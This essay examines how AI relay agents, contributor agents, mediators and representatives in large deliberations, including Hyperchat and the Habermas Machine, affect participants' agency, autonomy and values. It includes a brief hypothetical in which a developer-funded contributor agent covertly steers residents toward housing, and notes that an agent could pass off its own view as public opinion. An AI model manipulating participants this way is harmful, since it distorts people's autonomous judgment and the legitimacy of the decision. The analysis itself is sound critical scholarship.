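# Preserving human agency, autonomy and values in large deliberations between humans and AI

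## Background: large deliberations with AI, and what agency, autonomy and values mean in them

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they make a collective decision. Juries, parliaments, parish councils and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot to reflect a population, and the members study an issue before making recommendations. In the past few years, AI systems built on large language models, which read and write ordinary text, have begun to take part. Some pass messages between small groups or supply facts, while others draft joint statements or speak for people who are absent. Mixed deliberation, which some researchers call hybrid deliberation, is discussion that both humans and AI systems contribute to or shape.

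This kind of help is attractive because it might let a thousand people discuss one question together in an hour. Whether they would still be thinking for themselves, and whether the result would be theirs, depends on what the AI does and on what it means for a result to be theirs.

### Why deliberative democrats care about reasons

A group can settle a question without deliberating, by voting on first impressions, bargaining, or leaving the matter to whoever is in charge. Deliberative democrats, the political theorists who put discussion at the centre of democracy, think such decisions can lack legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision that binds them even when they disagree with it. The Yale theorist Landemore explains in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* that, on this view, laws are legitimate only to the extent that they result from public, inclusive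 deliberation among free and equal individuals.

*What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by Gutmann and Thompson, grounds deliberation in respect for people as autonomous agents who take part in governing their own society, rather than merely as "objects of legislation". One way people take part is by giving reasons and responding to them. For example, if a council closes a bus route and explains that it carried nine people a day, passengers can check the figure, dispute it and try to reverse the decision the next year. Without an explanation, they would have no reasoning to contest. Gutmann and Thompson's definition of deliberative democracy therefore requires reasons that others can understand and accept, and decisions that bind for a time but stay open to challenge. They expect people who get less than they wanted to accept a decision more readily when others have weighed their claims on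 the merits rather than by their bargaining power.

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher whom Gutmann and Thompson credit with reviving the idea, gave it a stricter form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his discourse principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Under the rules of such discourse, anyone able to speak and act may join, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Only the "unforced force of the better argument" should sway participants.

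Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher whose 1989 essay is one of the founding texts of deliberative democracy, pictured a whole association of citizens justifying its terms to one another in public argument. Habermas thought this was neither possible nor desirable for an entire society. He proposed instead that parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate formally while everyone else talks in an unregulated way, and that the public's concerns reach these institutions through the media, parties and associations. Landemore doubts that this works. She argues that some people never get a hearing in the wider public sphere, and that the gap between what the public wants and what institutions enact can be very large.

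Some other critics reject more of the theory and, following the political scientist William Riker, regard the "common good" that law might serve as an illusion. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge a recurring complaint that unwritten norms about what counts as proper argument exclude some people. This complaint is especially relevant to deliberations with AI, because a machine that rewords people's contributions could either soften those norms or enforce them on everybody.

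### Why deliberation does not scale

Suppose a city of 200,000 people has $40 million to divide among housing, buses, parks and flood defences. If eight residents meet for an hour and share the time equally, each can speak for seven and a half minutes. With 100 residents, each has 36 seconds. With 1,000, each has 3.6 seconds, about long enough to name one priority.

There is even less time for people to reply to each other. Eight residents form 28 pairs, so every resident could talk directly with every other for a minute, one pair at a time, in half an hour. A hundred residents form 4,950 pairs, and giving each pair a minute would take more than 82 hours.

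*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023), a paper on software that links small groups, cites communication research that puts the ideal size for live deliberation at four to seven people. As a group nears ten, people stop conversing and take turns giving monologues. Landemore puts the upper limit for deliberation much higher, probably between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Large assemblies usually do much of their talking at small tables, which accounts for some of the difference.

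Splitting the crowd into small rooms gives everyone time to speak, but people hear only the arguments made in their own room. If 1,000 residents sit in 200 rooms of five, each has 12 minutes, but a good argument made in one room doesn't reach the other 199.

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the Deliberative Poll, calls the wider difficulty a trilemma. Reformers want mass participation, real deliberation and political equality, but familiar institutions that achieve two of these tend to fail at the third. The city could draw 150 residents by lot and give them a month with the evidence. Everyone would have an equal chance of selection and the discussion might be excellent, but more than 99.9% of the city would take no part. Open meetings would mostly attract people with free evenings and strong opinions. A referendum would count every vote equally but give hardly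 anyone a reason to read up on flood risk, since a single vote will almost certainly not change the result. Fishkin does not consider the trilemma unavoidable. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to deliberate in local groups, but cost has been the obstacle.

*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 members, and that the usual choice is between meaningful deliberation for a few and superficial participation for many. Reading and grouping thousands of contributions and keeping order once required trained staff, but AI software now does much of that work at little extra cost per participant. Landemore suggests giving up the ideal of everyone in one conversation and accepting an approximation, such as many people working on parts of a question while algorithms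 handle the connections.

However, she would not call it deliberation if an AI read an essay from every resident and turned the essays into a budget. This would give a far more detailed picture of opinion than a poll does, but no resident would have responded to another's reasons.

### Five roles for an AI

An AI could do any of five jobs in the budget discussion. The jobs differ in whether the AI adds anything of its own and whether it speaks for a real person.

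A **relay agent** passes what people say in one small group to another and adds no views. If a resident in room 12 points out that flood defences qualify for a matching national grant, the relay agent raises the point in room 13's conversation. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* describes software in which one AI agent summarises each room's talk at intervals and another, which the developers call a surrogate agent, voices the summary in a neighbouring room. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a swarm of such agents in a system named Hyperchat AI.

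A **contributor agent** adds information or arguments of its own, which may be ones that nobody in the city has thought of. It might tell room 13 that applications for the grant close in March, or argue that parks serve two priorities because they also soak up floodwater. Researchers have already put such agents into workplaces. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) studies AI that joins in while colleagues talk.

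An **AI mediator** summarises views or drafts joint statements for people who take part themselves. After the residents have talked in their rooms, it might write a group statement, which it offers as their shared position. For example, the statement could give half the money to housing on condition that the early buses keep running. The residents then criticise the draft. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works this way.

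An **AI representative** is an agent that takes part in a deliberation on behalf of a particular person who is absent. For example, a nurse who works nights might tell her agent that she depends on the 5 a.m. bus and cares little about parks. The agent argues for early buses while she works, and afterwards she can read what it said and correct it. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to such agents, treats being able to inspect and correct the agent as essential to the role.

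A **simulated participant** has no such person behind it. The city might instruct a model to play "a typical night-shift worker", or to play 500 invented residents who match the census. Simulation could in theory reach everyone at once, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* puts it, but the people it stands in for cannot update how it portrays them. Researchers have mostly used it to test hypotheses, where an error misleads a study but does not affect a real decision such as the bus timetable. Errors are likely. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the underlying model's leanings as a debate went on.

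These roles overlap. A relay agent has to choose what to leave out of a summary, and a mediator that proposes a compromise nobody voiced contributes a new idea.

### Agency and autonomy

In a large deliberation with AI, agency is a person's power to act in the process and affect its result. Autonomy is forming and revising one's views through one's own reflection, free of manipulation. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move a person are independent and authentically hers.

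A resident can have agency or autonomy without the other. If the council signed the building contracts last week, even the most thoughtful participant has autonomy but no agency, because she can no longer affect the decision. If her vote breaks a tie, but she cast it because an AI told her a false story about the bus company, she has a lot of agency but, on that question, little autonomy.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a view someone's own. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences, ask whether one wants to have them, and keep or change them accordingly. He also required that this reflection be free of manipulation, which is hard to guarantee. Critics point out that whatever distorted a preference may also have distorted the reflection on it, so each endorsement seems to need a further endorsement. Christman tries to avoid this regress by asking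 how the person came to hold the view, and whether she would feel alienated from it if she reflected on that process. Joseph Raz adds a condition outside the person's mind. She needs an adequate range of options to choose from, as well as mental competence and independence from coercion and manipulation.

An example shows how these accounts differ. A resident leaves the discussion preferring housing to flood defences and is content with her view. She then learns that a property developer paid for the contributor agent in her room and told it to mention the housing waiting list whenever anybody raised flooding. On Christman's account, if she disowns the view once she knows where it came from, it was not autonomously hers, even though she had been content with it. Suppose instead that the agent put no pressure on anyone but left parks off the list of options. Her reasoning might be faultless,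 but she would still have lost an option without knowing it, which is Raz's concern. Enríquez and colleagues turn similar worries into a design rule, holding that a technology violates agency and autonomy if it distorts the information people need, limits their available actions without their knowledge, or presses them toward particular conclusions.

Autonomy does not require residents to think alone. Work on "relational autonomy", much of it by feminist philosophers, stresses that people form their views, and even their sense of themselves, largely through relations with others. Deliberation would be pointless if a neighbour's argument never changed anyone's mind. So someone persuaded by an AI's argument has not necessarily lost autonomy. Perfect independence would be an unfair standard, and Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody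 reaches. People also bully and flatter each other in meetings without AI, so it makes more sense to compare a mixed deliberation with one of those meetings than with the ideal.

Both individuals and groups claim to govern themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens by noting the resemblance between the two claims. But a group's autonomy doesn't guarantee its members' autonomy, or vice versa. A city that holds a binding vote formally governs itself even if a campaign misled half the voters. Conversely, every resident might reason soundly while the default settings in a vendor's software determine the outcome. A resident who loses the vote keeps her own autonomy, even though the group decided against her.

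Habermas argued that private and public autonomy depend on each other and that neither comes first. Individual rights secure private autonomy, popular sovereignty expresses public autonomy, and together they let citizens understand themselves as authors of the laws they live under. In practice, an AI can help one at the expense of the other. An AI mediator that produces an agreed text in ten minutes makes it easier for a city to act collectively, but it gives each resident only ten minutes to work out what she thinks.

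### Three senses of "in the loop"

Developers of mixed deliberation sometimes promise that human values will stay "in the loop". This can mean at least three claims of very different strength. Here, *v* stands for the views people bring, and *F*(*v*) for the budget the whole process, AI included, produces from them.

**Presence** is the weakest: humans supply some of the input. It says only that *v* went in.

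**Responsiveness** means that the result would have been different if people's views had been different. Formally, *F*(*v′*) is not the same as *F*(*v*) for some other set of views *v′*. Presence does not guarantee responsiveness. A thousand residents could type long comments into a system whose drafting model tends to produce compromises and would propose $10 million for each priority whatever they wrote. Responsiveness also varies in degree and direction. A process that gave parks less money the more people asked for them would meet this definition, although nobody would want it.

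**Endorsement** is a stricter condition, met when people would accept the result as theirs after informed reflection. Suppose the system tracks the residents' views faithfully, so parks would have got more money if residents had wanted that. But an AI fact sheet overstated the cost of flood defences tenfold, and the residents, thinking the job hopeless, cut that line to $2 million. The result responds to their views, but they would reject it once they learned the true cost.

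Endorsement is the sense closest to legitimacy. Christman describes an "endorsement constraint", common to most forms of liberalism, on which principles for exercising political power are legitimate only if the people subject to them can reasonably endorse them. Endorsement is also the hardest sense to observe, because it concerns what people *would* accept. A difficulty Christman raises about hypothetical reflection in moral theory also applies here. If we imagine the reflection an ordinary person would usually manage, her approval may carry little weight, but if we imagine a perfectly reasonable version of her reflecting, the approval no longer comes from her.

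An official who guessed the ideal budget without consulting anyone might, by luck, produce one that every resident would endorse on reflection, despite having no responsiveness to residents at all. Endorsement is therefore the strongest sense only when the other two are also met. Ratification, a final human vote that a result needs before it takes effect, replaces a guess about what people would endorse with their actual decision. But a voter who has had five minutes with the draft has not done much informed reflection.

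### People outside the room

The 1,000 participants are half of one percent of the city, but the other residents will live with the budget too. A central objection of the political philosopher Cristina Lafont is that giving small deliberative bodies real power means asking everyone else to defer blindly to conclusions they did not reach and may reject. In a Deliberative Poll on pensions in Japan in 2011, support for privately invested accounts fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after it. Someone who supported the accounts and did not take part could reasonably ask why the participants' revised views should count for more than her own. Fishkin answers that she need not defer blindly, because a well-run event produces identifiable reasons for the change, and in Japan the reason was the risk of being responsible for one's own retirement. This answer works best if the reasons reach her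 in a form she can check, which is hard to ensure when an AI has summarised them.

Some people are absent because of how meetings work. Enríquez and colleagues list working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers among those whom town halls and public hearings systematically exclude. The nurse is in this group, and a representative that she can correct might serve her well. Others have a stake but no vote, such as children, commuters and the people in the village downstream that gets the water if the city builds a wall. Habermas's discourse principle covers everyone a norm might affect, including the villagers, but his principle for legitimate law refers to the assent of citizens, which leaves them out.

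Future generations are the extreme case. A flood wall that the city builds now may still be standing in 2100, and most of the people who will depend on it then have not been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Habermas observes that "all affected" could, at the limit, include the unborn, and that this creates a difficulty for the theory. When a few living people argue on behalf of everyone who will ever be affected, their dialogue loses most of its advantage over one person imagining the argument alone. An AI agent that speaks for the residents of 2100, however carefully it is made, is still a simulated participant, because none of those residents can correct it.

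Gutmann and Thompson offer a more modest way to include such people. They distinguish between who may deliberate and who is owed a justification. The residents of 2100 cannot take part, but the people dividing the $40 million still owe them a reason for how much they spend on the wall.

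## The case for humans and AI agents talking in linked small groups

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI, expects AI agents to surpass most employees at expert work. In *Collective Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that managers will increasingly leave important decisions to AI once it looks like the better analyst. He thinks this is dangerous because many of those decisions depend on human values and interests as well as knowledge. He would rather have large groups of people deliberate alongside AI agents, with the agents providing facts and analysis while the people argue about what to do. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2025) describe software for this in *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* and promise that human values will "remain inherently in the loop".

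Most of the people who have studied the software work for Unanimous AI, which sells it on a platform named Thinkscape. Their co-authors are mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. Unanimous AI (2026) launched a forecasting product in the same announcement as the team's study of basketball forecasts. The comparison behind each result therefore deserves a close look, though this commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the results.

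### How Hyperchat works

Suppose 100 of the residents dividing the $40 million log on to Hyperchat, which its developers also call Conversational Swarm Intelligence. The software splits them into 20 rooms of five, within the ideal range of four to seven people. They can talk by text, voice or video.

The developers took the idea for linking the rooms from schools of fish. Each fish reacts to a few neighbours, which react to others, so a warning can cross the whole school with no fish in charge. People can't link groups this way, because they lose track of their own conversation when they try to follow another. Hyperchat therefore puts a relay agent in every room to follow the conversation and pick out the main points. Each point consists of a position, the reasons for or against it, and an estimate of how strongly people hold it.

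A central program, the matching engine, decides where each point goes. In the version that Rosenberg and colleagues used for basketball, the engine records every argument each room has already heard, from its members or its relay agent, and sends only new ones. It picks the new argument most likely to challenge the room's prevailing opinion. If room 7 favours housing, its relay agent will probably present a case for flood defences made in another room. The agent uses conversational language, and argues more emphatically the more strongly people elsewhere hold the view. Room 7 may be persuaded or may object. Either response gives the relay agents something new to pass on, and points that change minds spread to more rooms.

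In linked small groups, a domineering speaker can interrupt only four other people. A relay agent restates the speaker's point in other rooms, without the speaker's rank or volume behind it, and the point reaches the rest of the group only if it wins support there. The person who talks first also has less influence than usual, because the 20 rooms start with 20 different ideas.

While people talk, a language model reads their messages and estimates which option each person supports and how strongly. Participants see the totals on a live graph, which covers only their own room at first, then adds one or two others, and finally includes everybody. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this order to reduce herding. When time runs out, the software computes the group's answer from its estimates, without a vote.

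To include thousands of people, the developers propose groups of groups, with a matching engine at each level. Rosenberg also proposes running the conversation in batches, with relay agents carrying the arguments of earlier participants to later ones. In the extreme case, a single latecomer would question one agent that represents everyone who took part earlier, and none of them would be there to correct it. These larger designs remain mostly proposals. The biggest groups in the published work had about 250 people, and Rosenberg lists tests with many thousands as future research.

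### Why a separate agent adds the facts

Relay agents only carry messages, so organisers who want AI knowledge in the discussion add a contributor agent to each room. One agent could do both jobs, but Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues separated them so that participants can tell which points came from people in other rooms and which came from AI.

This matters because the two kinds of message are evidence of different things. If a relay agent reports that the riverside streets flooded twice last winter, a resident learns about the flooding and that some of her neighbours care about it, whereas from a contributor agent's report she learns only about the flooding. An agent that mixed the two kinds of message could pass off its own view as public opinion.

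The separation between what the contributor agent says and what people say is clearest in the room where a fact first appears. If someone in room 3 repeats the contributor agent's figure and the relay agent carries it to room 9, participants there will see it as a point that people made.

The first contributor agents waited for questions, but *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* describes newer ones that speak without being asked. A language model scores the recent conversation for gaps, such as a claim that conflicts with known evidence or a doubt about a fact. The agent can answer a direct question quickly, but if the gap is minor, it waits until enough conversation has passed since it last spoke. It then searches the web and posts a short message with the source attached.

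Every room has its own contributor agent, so different rooms get different facts. Rosenberg expects useful facts to spread from room to room and useless ones to fade, just as human arguments do. His claim that people stay in control rests mainly on the idea that an AI's point spreads only as far as people take an interest in it.

### What the relay studies found

The earliest studies measured how much people said. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), groups of 25 made 30% more contributions in linked rooms than in an ordinary chat room, and the amount each person contributed varied 7.2% less. In another study, groups of 48 discussing AI's effect on jobs produced 51% more content, and the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37% smaller.

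Later work tested the groups' accuracy. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and gave them four minutes to choose among ten possible counts. When people answered a survey alone, the average person was off by 55%, and the average of all the answers was off by 25%. When the crowd talked in 47 linked rooms, the estimate the software drew from their conversation was off by 12%, or 82 gumballs. GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, was off by 42%. But the study tested only one crowd on one jar, so the close estimate may have been luck, and the survey might have done better on a second jar.

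The group IQ test is stronger evidence, because it had many questions. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, gave groups of about 35 people a standard test of visual puzzles, with four minutes for each. The groups got 80.5% right. People who took the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points, and the researchers set that average at an IQ of 100. The groups' score then converts to

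IQ = 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 ≈ 128,

which would put an individual in the 97th percentile. On one puzzle the groups' early favourite was wrong. The right answer took the lead after 62 seconds, fell back as people argued, and pulled clear at 106 seconds.

To estimate how much of the gain came from the AI agents and how much from pooling answers, the researchers drew individual tests at random and sorted them into simulated rooms. They took the most popular answer in each room, then the most popular across rooms. Over 10,000 repetitions, the simulated groups averaged 64.1%, equivalent to an IQ of 115, which leaves 16 percentage points of the gain unexplained. Because people in the simulated rooms never spoke to each other, the remaining gain could come from the relay agents, from the way the software weighs conviction, or from five people discussing a puzzle. To separate these explanations,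 the researchers would have needed to test real rooms of five with no relay agent, which they did not do.

*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* leaves the same gap. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of 75 people to think of new uses for surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group spent 12 minutes in one big chat room and 12 minutes in 15 linked rooms, with the order reversed for the second group. Of the 147 people who filled in the survey afterwards, 75% preferred the linked rooms, and more than 80% said they felt more heard there and felt more ownership of the answers. But a chat room with 75 people typing at once is a weak baseline, and the survey measured how people felt about the ideas rather than how good the ideas were.

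Sport is a tougher test because bookmakers' odds are a demanding benchmark. Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, had groups of 20 to 25 fans spend five minutes on each of 59 baseball games. They counted a forecast as high-confidence if the group's computed answer was a win by at least 1.5 runs. In the 2026 basketball study, groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted results "against the spread", a handicap that bookmakers set to make each side roughly an even bet. The groups reached a toss-up on six of the 56 games and made no forecast for those.

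| Forecasts | Games | Correct | Expected from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, high confidence | 27 | 78% | 57% |
| Baseball, low confidence | 32 | 41% | 53% |
| Baseball, all | 59 | 58% | about 55% |
| Basketball, livelier conversations | 38 | 68% | 50% |
| Basketball, quietest quarter | 12 | 42% | 50% |
| Basketball, all | 50 | 62% | 50% |

The rows for all games are a better guide to what the method does than the best rows, which the developers emphasise. In baseball, the groups' record was only about three points better than the odds implied. In basketball it was 12 points better, although coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). The groups also beat 36 of the 43 fans who had made at least 12 individual forecasts.

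Predictions from the livelier basketball conversations were more accurate than chance (p = 0.017), which Rosenberg and colleagues interpret as a sign that deliberation makes groups more accurate. It might, but people may also have more to say about games where the evidence is clear. In baseball, predictions from lively conversations were 88% accurate when the group ended up confident and 31% accurate when it did not.

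Unanimous AI's *New Study* (2026) reported that connected teams beat prediction markets by seven points. The paper compared the accuracy of only the groups' livelier conversations with that of Polymarket, a large prediction market, and even then the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062).

### What contributor agents add

In 2024 the team tested people and contributor agents together on fantasy baseball, in which entrants spend a fixed budget on real players and score points for those players' performance. The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making* summarises the results. Groups of 25, split into linked rooms of five, entered ten contests. In half of the contests, each room also had an "Infobot", a contributor agent loaded with baseball statistics that people could question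 as they would a teammate.

With or without the Infobot, the groups did well, outscoring 72% of the people who picked a team alone. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reported a slightly lower figure, 66%, over 11 weeks of fantasy football without contributor agents. Most participants (85%) agreed that the Infobot's information had made their decisions stronger, and 4% disagreed. But teams picked with the Infobot scored only slightly higher than teams picked without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

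Baseball depends so much on chance that five contests on each side were too few to clearly show anything but a very large benefit, so the result doesn't show that the Infobot was useless. But the 85% measures how helpful people found the agent, and there is no matching evidence that it helped. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* and Rosenberg's chapter both give the figure as 87% and leave out the inconclusive comparison of scores.

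The one significant effect was that members' shares of the conversation were more even when the Infobot was present (p = 0.039), perhaps because having a statistic to cite makes hesitant people more willing to speak. This may be the study's most encouraging result for agency, although a person can speak as much as everyone else and still have no effect on the decision.

The November 2026 study of proactive agents had a better design. Researchers put baseball fans in groups of four or five, randomly assigned a contributor agent to half the groups, and switched which groups had it after each question. Over 34 games, the agent reduced the error in predicting the winner and margin by 25% (p = 0.006), and groups with it picked 76% of winners, against 60% for groups without it. It didn't reduce the error in predicting total runs. When the researchers analysed both kinds of question together, the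 benefit for picking winners was no longer significant (p = 0.073), so the result needs repeating.

The agent sent 18% of the messages in its rooms, but it didn't displace human conversation, since people typed as much as they did without it.

The researchers suspect that the fans were mostly guessing about total runs, and that contributor agents help only people who already know the subject fairly well. If so, the agents might help a nurse argue about buses, whose timetable she knows, but do little for her on flood engineering, where she needs more help.

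### Are human values in the loop?

In the weakest sense they are. Every room is full of people, so Hyperchat guarantees presence. Responsiveness is harder to establish, because the software computes the result from its own reading of what people type. In the basketball study, each group chose between teams A and B and decided whether to risk 10 or 20 points on its choice. The group's answer was a weighted average,

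*x* = −2*w*(A, 20) − *w*(A, 10) + *w*(B, 10) + 2*w*(B, 20),

where each *w* is the share of support that the software assigned to an option. A result below −0.08 meant team A and one above +0.08 meant team B.

Suppose three people in a group of five lean towards A and the software places them 10 points towards it, while two are sure of B and are placed 20 points towards it. The average is 2 points towards B, so the group picks B although most of its members preferred A. The result still depends on what members think, but also on how sure they sound. This may be sensible in forecasting, where certainty sometimes comes from knowledge. It is harder to defend for a city budget, because a resident who writes "I suppose the early buses matter" may need them as badly as one who demands them.

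The live graph is a partial safeguard because people can see where the group is heading and object. But the graph shows an estimate of their views, and the software would also have to interpret any objections.

The studies also provide little evidence about endorsement, because most of the tasks had right answers. Researchers could check a group's estimate of the gumballs in a jar or its prediction of a game's winner against the facts, but they could not do the same for a group's view on whether a city should prefer parks to buses.

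The team has occasionally tried questions of value. In 2023, 80 people discussed the Republican presidential primary and settled on a preferred candidate in six minutes, giving more than 200 reasons. On July 4, 2026, Unanimous AI (2026) had 250 Americans debate their country's greatest contributions to the world, and in under 20 minutes they raised more than 90 ideas and chose three. These exercises show that a large group can converge quickly on such a question, but not whether a different crowd would have reached a different answer or whether participants still agreed with the result the next day. The closest evidence of endorsement is the feeling of ownership in the brainstorming study, but that study was about traffic cones rather than a question of value.

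The matching engine could affect people's autonomy because it chooses which arguments they hear. Suppose 18 of the 20 rooms favour housing and two favour flood defences. To challenge the 18, the engine would probably draw on the two dissenting rooms, so ten people's arguments could repeatedly reach the other 90. This helps the minority be heard, provided the relay agent's summary preserves its case, but residents who keep hearing objections might overestimate how many of their neighbours share them.

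Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues explain that the engine challenges people partly to measure their reactions, because people who merely agree reveal little about how convinced they are. A resident might reasonably want to know that an objection she hears is also a test of her confidence.

The developers reply that the engine challenges whatever a group currently believes rather than pushing it towards a fixed conclusion, and that the group can push back. This differs from propaganda, and most human meetings would benefit from someone who raised the missing argument. The system also stores every assertion with the arguments for and against it, so it can produce a "forensic report" on how a group reached its answer. Because the report is itself a machine's account of what persuaded participants, it would be most useful if they could check it against the full transcript.

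The developers designed contributor agents to give evidence, not opinions. But the choice of evidence can also sway people, and language models can be persuasive. In one room of the November study, fans favoured Boston over San Francisco, partly because they doubted San Francisco's pitching. The agent pointed out that San Francisco's starting pitcher had done well lately, and the group's preference for Boston weakened. Boston won by two runs. The agent gave no opinion and its evidence was relevant, but it had still chosen which relevant fact to mention.

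The developers' broadest reply is that their approach is safer than the alternatives. David Baltaxe, the president of Unanimous AI, calls it the "safest pathway" for bringing AI agents into the workforce, because people and agents deliberate together instead of one replacing the other (Unanimous AI, 2026). This is persuasive when the alternative is an official who asks a model to write a budget and signs it, since a hundred residents in linked rooms would have far more chance to shape that budget. The studies give much less reason to prefer Hyperchat to ordinary small groups with a good human facilitator and a vote at the end, because none of them made that comparison. Rosenberg lists keeping people in control and protecting their agency and autonomy among the tasks for future work.

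Researchers could test the promise by recruiting several crowds with different priorities and giving them all a question like the $40 million budget. Some crowds would deliberate in linked rooms, and others in rooms of the same size without relay agents. If the budgets from the linked rooms differed in the same way as the crowds' initial priorities, that would be evidence of responsiveness. A week later, after reading how their group reached its result, participants could vote on it privately, as a first test of endorsement.

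## The case for AI mediators that draft while people judge

Hyperchat's software infers from how people talk what they want, but supporters of AI mediators would rather ask people directly. They think AI should do the reading, sorting and drafting that make large deliberations expensive, while people supply every opinion and judge every result.

Landemore argues for this division of labour using the example of France's Great National Debate of 2019, President Macron's response to the Yellow Vest protests. About 500,000 people went to some 10,000 local meetings, and the government's website collected 1.9 million contributions. But people could not reply to each other on the website, and the local meetings had no facilitators to make sure everyone could speak. Landemore suggests that AI could facilitate, translate, check facts and group similar arguments, leaving people free to judge how good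 each proposal is and how far they agree with it.

### Four principles

Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for any AI on a deliberation platform:

- **Preserve agency and autonomy.** AI should inform people's choices without making them.
- **Encourage mutual respect.** AI may suggest a less insulting wording, but it should leave the disagreement in place.
- **Promote equality and inclusiveness.** Translation and plain language let more people take part, and limits on posting stop a few people or bots from dominating.
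- **Augment active citizenship rather than substitute for it.** AI can help people find information and express their views, but people should do the deliberating.

Some kinds of AI help easily fit all four. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each political argument an assistant that suggested politer messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and neither changed position on the policy. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them reflect on their own views without steering them. Their group discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a quality index than discussions among people who had not reflected, or had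 reflected unaided.

Enríquez and colleagues call the four principles necessary and sufficient. They reject efficiency as a guiding principle because understanding other people takes time, and they reject user satisfaction because people may prefer being flattered to being challenged. They argue that transparency isn't enough either, since a system could be open about how it manipulates people. These are good reasons not to replace the four principles, but they don't show that the four are sufficient. If a vendor keeps its software and records private, residents can't tell whether it follows any of the principles.

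The fourth principle is also hard to apply to AI that writes. Enríquez and colleagues approve of AI that *discovers* agreement in what people have written, but warn that using AI to *generate* consensus statements risks replacing deliberation. Yet they cite the Habermas Machine, which generates such statements, as an example of AI that identifies agreement. Whether it violates the principle depends on how much of the deliberation it leaves to people.

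### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) model the machine on a "caucus mediator", who meets each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to each other.

Suppose five residents use it to discuss what to prioritize in the $40 million budget. Each spends five minutes writing a short opinion, with reasons. A language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.

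A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the 16. It reads her opinion and gives every statement a score for how much she is likely to agree with it. If two statements have scores *r* and *s*, the predicted probability that she prefers the first is

*P* = e^*r* / (e^*r* + e^*s*).

The probability is one half when the two scores are equal, and it rises as the first statement's score increases relative to the second's. The developers trained this model on rankings by earlier participants.

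The software then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as votes, and keeps the winner. It repeats the whole process to produce several winners, which are the only statements the residents see. The residents rank these statements, and the same election rule uses their real rankings to pick the group's initial statement.

Next, each resident writes a private critique of that statement. The language model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement to write new candidates, which go through another simulated election. The residents rank the revised statements selected by that election, then say whether they prefer the winning revision or the initial statement. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

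In their critiques, residents respond to a text that contains other people's views, which partly addresses Landemore's objection to AI that merely combines people's essays. But residents never respond to each other directly.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose the five residents rank three statements: one that puts housing first, one that puts flood defences first, and a compromise that funds housing but keeps the early buses and starts the flood wall.

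| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Housing | Compromise | Flood |
| Ben | Housing | Compromise | Flood |
| Chloe | Flood | Compromise | Housing |
| Dev | Flood | Compromise | Housing |
| Ella | Compromise | Housing | Flood |

If only first choices counted, the compromise would come last with one vote. But Chloe, Dev and Ella prefer it to Housing, and Ana, Ben and Ella prefer it to Flood, so it beats each rival 3–2. The Schulze method always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, so the compromise wins.

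Now suppose Ana swaps her second and third choices. Flood then beats the compromise 3–2, the compromise still beats Housing 3–2, and Housing still beats Flood 3–2, so each statement loses to one of the others.

The Schulze method handles circles by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and one statement outranks another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. In Ana's group every victory is 3–2, so the three statements tie and the group needs a tie-breaker.

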